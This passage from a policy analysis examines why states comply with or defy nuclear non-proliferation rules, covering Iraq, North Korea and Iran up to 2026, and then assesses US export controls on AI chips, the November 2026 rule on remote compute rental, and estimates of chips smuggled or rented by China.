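South Africa shares much of their anger over disarmament but accepted the protocol anyway, so resentment alone does not make a state refuse. Resentment seems to matter more when a state also has technology to hide or a rival to put pressure on. The combined effect on the regime is still large. Müller (2013), in *Stability of the NPT Hinges on Justice*, observed that every attempt in the previous decade to strengthen the NPT's tools against proliferation had failed.

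The objectors have also shaped the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 2011 the NSG made the Additional Protocol a condition for sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, but it accepts a regional inspection arrangement in place of the protocol for the time being. The exception fits ABACC, the inspection agency run jointly by Argentina and Brazil. Both countries were NSG members by then, and either could have blocked the rule because the group decides by consensus.

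### What moved each state

The table gives the year in which each state became a full member of the NPT.

| State | Outside pressure | Benefit | Voice in the rules | Domestic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (1981) | Suppliers' conditions | Prospect of reactors | A seat in the NPT talks; the 1995 resolution | Sadat's turn to the West |
| West Germany (1975) | Strong, from allies and Moscow | Détente and nuclear trade | Changes to the draft, won through Washington | New government in 1969 |
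| South Africa (1991) | Sanctions, mostly over apartheid | An end to isolation | Little | De Klerk's reforms |
| China (1992) | Strong on missiles, weaker on the NPT | Status, later reactor imports | None in the NPT; a veto in the NSG | Gradual opening from 1978 |
| Argentina (1995) | Export restrictions | Credit, technology, access to Brazil's plants | Joint author of ABACC's rules | Democracy, then economic reform |
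| Brazil (1998) | Export restrictions | Credit, technology, access to Argentina's plants | A seat in the NPT talks; joint author of ABACC's rules | Democracy, then economic reform |

All six states had something to gain abroad, and most had recently changed their government or its direction. Six cases are too few to show how much each of so many causes contributed. They are also all states that joined. India stayed out, although it too faced export restrictions and opened its economy from 1991.

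Having a say in the negotiations seems to have affected how states accepted the rules more than whether they accepted them. Brazil and India both sat on the Geneva committee that discussed the NPT, yet rejected the resulting treaty. West Germany was not on the committee but won changes, because the treaty was worth much less to Moscow and Washington without its signature.

In *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Rublee distinguishes persuasion, in which a state's preferences change, from social conformity, in which it complies to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Brazil and Egypt still call the nuclear order unjust decades after joining the NPT, so membership has not persuaded them that its terms are fair. Brazil may nevertheless have changed its mind about the bomb itself. Its 1988 constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and that restriction would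 still apply if the NPT collapsed. Egypt has made no comparable commitment, and its restraint depends more on what its neighbours do.

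## Members accused of breaking the rules: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Brazil and Egypt protest by refusing duties they never accepted, whereas the IAEA's board found Iraq, North Korea and Iran in breach of safeguards agreements they had accepted as members of the NPT. Other states responded with inspections, sanctions, bargains and bombing. These cases show how much enforcement can achieve and give some idea of how it affects the standing of the rules.

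### Iraq and the origin of the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak research reactor, which France had supplied under IAEA safeguards and which had not yet started up. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that Iraq had done only exploratory weapons work before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein ordered a much larger secret programme after it. He might have done so without the raid, but inspectors couldn't see the later work.

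After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made unrestricted inspection of Iraq a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors then found several secret efforts to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on undetected at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA staff had visited regularly to check declared fuel.

Iraq's cheating led the IAEA's board to approve the model Additional Protocol in 1997, to make undeclared nuclear work harder to hide. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material, and let them take samples there. Every other member was asked to accept these requirements, including the states that now refuse.

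UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. The UN Security Council had not voted to authorise the war, and the IAEA had just reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The occupying forces found none either. Libya gave up its own programme that December, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korean officials have cited both countries as proof that a government which disarms invites attack. That argument is hard to rebut, although North Korea also had other reasons to want the bomb.

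### North Korea and the limits of sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples showed it had done so several times, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that probably held waste from the separation. North Korea refused and, on 12 March, gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

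In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993.

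Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty illegal for lack of proper notice. Governments generally treat North Korea as having left, though some UN documents describe its status as uncertain, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). The treaty's other members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

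North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. Over those years the Council voted unanimously to tighten sanctions several times, starting with arms and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports, yet North Korea kept its weapons. As Miller's work on sanctions would predict, the threat of losing trade had little effect on North Korea, which had almost no trade with the United States. China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, wanted to restrain the country without causing it to collapse.

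In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had reported on sanctions evasion, ending 14 years of monitoring. Britain says Russia was by then using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. The sanctions themselves remain in force because any permanent member could also veto their repeal.

### Iran from the first finding to the American exit

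Iran's dispute with inspectors became public in 2002, when an exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then learned of nuclear material and experiments that Iran had concealed since the 1980s. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily while negotiating with Britain, France and Germany. Iran later resumed some of the work it had paused for those talks, and in September 2005 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, with Russia and China abstaining.

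In February 2006 both voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, which the NPT itself does not forbid. Several of them also imposed sanctions. Iran called the requirement discriminatory and continued to enrich uranium.

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and to apply the Additional Protocol again. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions.

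The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits. The United States still left the deal in May 2018, objecting that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles, and restored its own sanctions. European companies that depended on the American market withdrew from Iran, although their governments still supported the deal. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and a separate rule requiring it to give the IAEA designs of new plants early. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%.

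This sequence suggests that Iran complied in exchange for benefits and reduced its compliance when they failed to arrive. In the terms of the earlier worked example, G fell and L probably did too. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, objects that the American exit can't justify a stockpile with no plausible civilian need. The objection is fair for the 60% uranium, which Iran may have produced partly as a bargaining counter. The exit also had no effect on Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement, which binds Iran independently of the 2015 deal.

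### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. It cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Inspectors had detected uranium traces there, which Western officials suspect came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and bombed nuclear facilities until 24 June. The United States struck three of them on 22 June.

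The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped, but the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, puts that stock at 440.9 kg when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Grossi has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

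The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left inspectors knowing much less about its nuclear programme. The inspectors left Iran for their own safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to many undamaged sites, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards inspecting the rest. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement that day. As in 2006, Iran responded to pressure by reducing inspection, which makes any further violation harder to detect.

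The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. According to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), a memorandum signed in June would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States waived some sanctions without ending them. The two sides soon disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz, resumed fighting and missed the 17 August deadline for a final agreement.

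### A Security Council that no longer agrees

The Council's votes on the two countries show how far enforcement has depended on the permanent members' relations with one another.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | Ask North Korea to stay in the NPT | Adopted; China abstained |
| October 2006 | First UN sanctions on North Korea | Adopted unanimously |
| December 2006 | First UN sanctions on Iran | Adopted unanimously |
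| June 2010 | Much heavier sanctions on Iran | Adopted; Russia and China in favour |
| December 2017 | Tighter oil limits for North Korea | Adopted unanimously |
| May 2022 | More sanctions on North Korea | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| March 2024 | Renew the North Korea expert panel | Vetoed by Russia |
| September 2026 | Renew the Iran expert panel | Vetoed by Russia and China |

The timing of the change fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the non-proliferation regime rests on collusion among great powers. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and then needed weapons from Iran and North Korea, which were both under sanctions. Better behaviour by North Korea can't explain the change, since it was testing long-range missiles that year.

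The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to prevent such a deadlock with a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal reported serious non-performance by Iran, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it had left the deal. A state that leaves an agreement may therefore lose the authority to enforce it, even when another state has violated it.

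Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). Russia and China call the move invalid and say that the UN's restrictions ended permanently when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired on 18 October 2025. The 30-day snapback period ended three weeks before that expiry, so Russia and China need to show that the three governments had no right to start the procedure.

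The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that, as a result, the sanctions committee has no chair and can't work. Russia and China rejected all eight experts whom the UN proposed for the committee's expert panel, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed the panel's renewal. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member, but China's government denies that they exist, so a Chinese company that ignores them has little to fear from it.

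### The referral and the argument over inspection

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution. The referral itself imposes no sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto a resolution.

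The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the referral and set out their case in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report a breach, but they say the board has repeatedly delayed doing so since June 2025 to give Iran more time. In a second statement for the four governments, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) adds that inspectors have not seen the highly enriched uranium for more than a year, and that Iran has not told them exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant is. She cites the IAEA's view that there is currently no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away.

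Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that attacks and continuing threats had made safe access "materially impossible". In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) points out that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors because of the danger. He cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend a treaty duty if events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He says the IAEA has never found even "one gram" of diverted material. In his view, the board is punishing the victim and ignoring the aggressors.

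The strikes can't excuse the breach that the board found in June 2025, because the uranium traces and Iran's poor answers about them came first. Al-Monitor (2026) separates that older charge from the standoff over the bombed sites, but people often confuse the two in public debate. The lack of proven diversion doesn't clear Iran either, because Article 19 of its safeguards agreement lets the board act when the IAEA can't verify that no material has been diverted.

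Iran's argument is stronger on the missing uranium, though still incomplete. Inspectors may be unable to enter a collapsed tunnel safely, but Iran could send them a written account of what was in it. The 2025 strikes did not damage thirteen of its declared facilities. The IAEA has kept inspecting nuclear sites in Ukraine during a war. Najafi's claim that Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its duties is hard to reconcile with the law suspending cooperation, or with his own appeal to treaty articles on suspension.

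A better defence would be that inspection is possible but dangerous for Iran. Israeli and American planners could use a report giving the location of 440 kg of uranium to decide where to bomb. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The safeguards agreement doesn't excuse a state from reporting for this reason. But its drafters didn't foresee that a government might bomb the inspected sites and then sponsor a resolution demanding access to them.

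The timing of the attacks has also damaged trust in the inspectors. Iran stresses that Israel struck one day after the board's finding in 2025. On the day of the first attack, Grossi said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited IAEA resolutions that call such attacks violations of international law, but Iran wants the agency to condemn the strikes outright. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that inspectors could not demand access to the attacked sites until the agency did so.

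Since the war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in early June and mid-September. Iran has little to hide at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and it needs Russia's help there. In November the IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" to return inspectors to other sites, but Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack. On 5 December its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The strait and Iran's ports were still under rival blockades.

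### Why Iran threatens to leave but stays

On 28 March 2026 Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a bill to withdraw from the NPT. The bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal and support new nuclear agreements with friendly countries. A spokesman for parliament's national security committee said the treaty "has had no benefit for us". The bill would need the Guardian Council's approval.

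The pressure grew in November, when the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a debate on leaving the treaty and a review of defence doctrine. The head of the parliamentary committee then said that parliament could pass an exit law very quickly once the leadership decided, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. But the Foreign Ministry said it had received no such decision, and that Iran remained a member and considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

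Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspectors can't see its uranium and its rivals can't be sure what it plans to do. Shahin Modarres, an analyst quoted by DW, argues that withdrawal would turn a dispute about compliance into an open declaration of intent. The treaty also requires three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States time to attack before Iran was legally free of it.

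Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that leaving the NPT could complicate Iran's civilian nuclear cooperation, especially with Russia. Russia has shielded Iran at the UN but does not want it to leave. Iran also bases its claim to enrich uranium on the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the treaty, an argument it would lose by leaving. Iran can use the threat of withdrawal to win concessions only while it remains a member.

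None of these reasons for staying requires Iran to think the treaty fair, and some could weaken. If the United States and Israel bomb Iran whether or not it leaves, fear of provoking them is no longer a reason to stay. Iran's present position also depends on Russian and Chinese protection. That position meets the formal terms of membership so poorly that Iran's inclusion among the NPT's 191 members is little evidence of how well the treaty works.

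### Do the attacks weaken other states' reasons to comply?

The earlier inequality assumed that only violators face punishment. Suppose instead that a state which keeps the rules also has some chance, q, of suffering the same attack. It now complies if

B < (p − q)C + G + L

For the same state as before, B = 10, C = 15, G = 3 and L = 2. If p is 0.7 and q rises from zero to 0.4, the right-hand side falls from 15.5 to 4.5 + 3 + 2 = 9.5. This is less than B, so the state stops complying. The threat deters only to the extent that obeying makes an attack less likely. B also rises if the government thinks a bomb would protect it from attack.

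Other governments could take opposite lessons from the attacks on Iran. A government that thinks Iran was punished for hiding nuclear work would raise its estimate of p and become more careful. One that thinks Iran was attacked because it had no bomb would raise its estimate of q. The second view has some basis, because American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested one. But Iran was not complying with the rules, so the strikes are a poor guide to what would happen to a state that let inspectors see everything.

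If the attacks are weakening compliance, the signs should appear first in countries that have no nuclear-armed ally and fear an American or Israeli attack. Those governments might suspend the Additional Protocol, withhold the locations of their nuclear plants, or start enriching uranium without a clear civilian need. Some might give notice of withdrawal from the treaty. If Canada and Japan cut back their cooperation just as much, fear of attack would be an unlikely explanation. Speeches condemning the strikes would not be enough evidence, since many governments can condemn an attack on Iran and see no reason to change their own conduct.

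So far, Iran, the member under attack, is the only one openly debating withdrawal. Votes on the IAEA board have moved towards enforcement. Its November 2025 resolution passed with 19 votes and 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The June 2026 resolution received 21 votes with ten abstentions, and the September referral received 23 with eight. The same three states voted against each time. The same 35 countries were on the board for all three votes, because its membership changes only after the agency's annual conference in late September. At least four of them moved towards censuring Iran after the second round of attacks had begun. Argentina, Chile and Peru co-sponsored the referral, though none of them is as closely protected by a nuclear-armed state as Japan is.

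The votes are weak evidence of what governments believe. Some may have wanted to please Washington, and others may have been reacting to Iran's missile attacks and the closure of the strait. A state can also vote to hold Iran to its safeguards agreement while privately concluding that it needs its own deterrent. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, three months after the first strikes on Iran. The pact breaks no rule, and its timing may have had more to do with an Israeli strike on Qatar eight days earlier.

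Russia and China have done more to change the rules. In November 2026 they joined Iran in telling the IAEA's board that full inspection could resume only after the attacks ended, the threats stopped and Iran received credible assurances, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. If other governments accepted that principle, any state that felt threatened could close its plants to inspectors and remain a member in good standing. The board has rejected it so far, and no other state has invoked it.

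Eighteen months is also too short to rule out a hidden reaction. Iraq expanded its secret programme after the Osirak raid in 1981, but inspectors did not discover it until 1991, after Iraq had lost a war and been forced to let them in.

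## What controls on AI chips have done so far

Iraq, North Korea and Iran broke safeguards agreements they had signed, but China has made no comparable promise about AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The controls on these chips are US law, and no treaty or Security Council decision obliges China to respect them. A Chinese company that obtains banned chips may break US law, but the Chinese state violates no obligation by allowing it. The duty to comply therefore falls on the companies that sell, move and operate the chips. How well the controls work depends on how those companies behave, whether third countries help Washington, and how much computing power, or "compute", the controls keep from Chinese developers.

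### From the first controls to the H200 sales

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. A year later BIS issued a second round of rules, which included *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). By then Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, was selling China products that fell just below the 2022 performance limits. The new rules restricted more of these chips and covered Chinese companies' offices abroad and much of the Middle East. BIS said the purpose was to deny China chips "critical for military advantage".

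In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the scheme to the Allies' rationing of supplies in the First World War. Close American allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in the middle group, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each received a quota equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies in these countries could get far more if Washington approved their security and business ties.

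The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the quotas were due to take effect, that it would not enforce them. It put no control on rented compute in their place for 18 months. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

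In December 2025 President Trump also reopened some direct sales by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a step below its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Between December and May, BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by a congressional committee and reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

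Many of those chips never arrived, because Beijing restricted H200 imports to push Chinese companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them.

### The rule of November 2026

The current controls date from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule formally repeals the quotas and adds two main licence requirements. (It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.)

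One requirement covers rented compute. Anyone supplying advanced chips under American export controls to any data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a very small cluster by current standards.

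A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs American permission before it starts serving such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving one have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses which video an app shows next.

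The other requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sales are reported. When BIS reviews other applications, it will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export law. These terms give the five governments, which had no part in writing the rule, a strong reason to help enforce it.

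The controls also affect countries other than the five. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that the United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for deals involving only pre-approved companies, and that new limits on chip designers will immediately disrupt some designers in Israel.

BIS's legal authority over rented compute is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had the authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. A company that relied on the earlier advice has good reason to resent this. The controls on rented compute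 have had a weak claim to obedience by Thomas Franck's standards of clear text and consistent application.

### Security and "long-arm jurisdiction"

The security argument is that the harm comes from using the compute, wherever the chips are. BIS warns that AI models trained with this compute could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-attacks and spread disinformation. If so, banning chip shipments to Shanghai achieves little while a company there can use the same chips in Malaysia over the internet.

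American officials also want to stay ahead commercially and technologically. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race". The H200 sales make it harder to defend the security case as consistent. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and took a share of the price, so it evidently thought some of the risk was worth accepting. Its defenders can answer that the H200 is an older design and that BIS vetted the buyers.

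China's foreign ministry condemned the rule the day after its release. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching national security and called the measure "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual phrase for applying one country's law to what foreigners do in another. The description is accurate, since a Singaporean company running a data centre in Malaysia for a Chinese customer now needs permission from Washington. Whether that breaks international law is as uncertain as it is for other American re-export rules.

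Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai quoted in the same article, called the rule discriminatory because it exempts eligible American companies from requirements that others must meet. BIS could answer that it can inspect and punish companies based in the United States more easily, though being based there doesn't guarantee compliance. In March 2026 US prosecutors brought smuggling charges against three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Chinese companies can also still rent compute in data centres inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). That exception fits the aim of keeping Chinese users where American officials can monitor them and cut them off better than it fits the aim of denying them compute. Some analysts expect BIS to close it.

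### Protest and cooperation in third countries

Malaysia has mostly cooperated, with some protest. It has more to lose than its neighbours because it has built the most data centres. In November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wants American chips must follow American rules, and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The government also pledged to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States has blacklisted.

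Some of this cooperation will become Malaysian law. Malaysia already requires permits to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, and it now plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import. This duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The United States could therefore change what Malaysian law requires by changing its control list, over which Malaysia has no say.

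On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would reject similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The condition concerns factories, so his position does not contradict his ministers' promises about data centres. He justified the concession by Malaysia's own interest, saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

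Compliance also looks affordable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that even six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of current construction would take only 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. Malaysia's willingness to investigate past smuggling is less clear. Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants re-exported chips, and that Malaysia could not act without shipping records. But smugglers are unlikely to have declared the chips accurately, so the lack of records is weak evidence that no chips were re-exported.

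Singapore drew a similar distinction before the rule. Its government said in February 2025 that it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but would not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deceit. Later that month it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecuting fraud under its own law let Singapore help the United States without conceding that American controls bind it.

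The states placed in the middle group in January 2025 never had to comply with their quotas, so their responses show only what they thought of the rules and how they bargained. Poland protested. The European Commission expressed concern that the limits covered only some EU members, and argued that Europe offered the United States an economic opportunity and posed no security risk. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 had already sold Chinese investments and begun removing Chinese equipment to secure American technology. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States agreed to build a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November Washington approved the export of advanced chips to G42. Being placed in a lower group seems to have made the Emirates more cooperative, because Washington offered a way out of it.

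### How much compute gets through

Researchers measure China's compute in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. The unit excludes differences in memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. Smuggling is secret and rental contracts are usually confidential, so every estimate below depends heavily on assumptions.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, drew on indictments and press investigations that pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected cases, Epoch estimated with 90% confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would have been about a third of all the compute in China.

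Epoch later checked trade records and found that China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods that pass through a third country, but this gap is very large.

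In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute, including what it rents abroad, in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals, and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article calculated that China's AI services and model training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that the country uses only 20% of its chips at any moment, which also gives a total of 2.8 million. The match depends on that assumption, since the total would be 5.6 million at 10% usage, which the article describes as possible, and 1.9 million at 30%.

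In a widely quoted forecast, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027 to come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the totals behind the rental figure. The table compares the forecast with the other estimates.

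| Source | What it covers | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled by end of 2025 | Known cases, adjusted for undetected ones | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | All compute | Count of chips; separate estimate of demand | 2.8 million by both |
| IFP, 2026 | Rented and smuggled | Count of supply by source | Rented 1 million of 4.6 million; smuggled about a fifth |
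| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented | Model of supply, using data on overseas sites | About a fifth of all compute |
| IFP, end of 2027 | Rented and smuggled | Forecast made before the November rule | Rented 2.8 million of 8.8 million; smuggled 7% |

IFP's smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 900,000, but 7% of 8.8 million is about 600,000, so the stock of smuggled chips would have to shrink in a year when the total nearly doubled. Old chips may drop out of the count, or the two percentages may measure different things. The rental figures are more consistent, and IFP and ChinaTalk broadly agree on the current share.

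Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because training a leading model takes a large cluster and overseas data centres hold these chips in larger clusters than most in China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplies about a third of the compute China can use for such training, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's model implies that if the new rule stopped half of this renting, China's compute for training the best models would, by the end of 2028, be five or six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

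That result depends on enforcement. Two of the largest sites with Chinese tenants belong to DayOne, a data-centre company in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a customer with a short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this customer is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS let such a customer describe most of its work as video recommendation, the exemption would cover much of the compute the rule was meant to stop.

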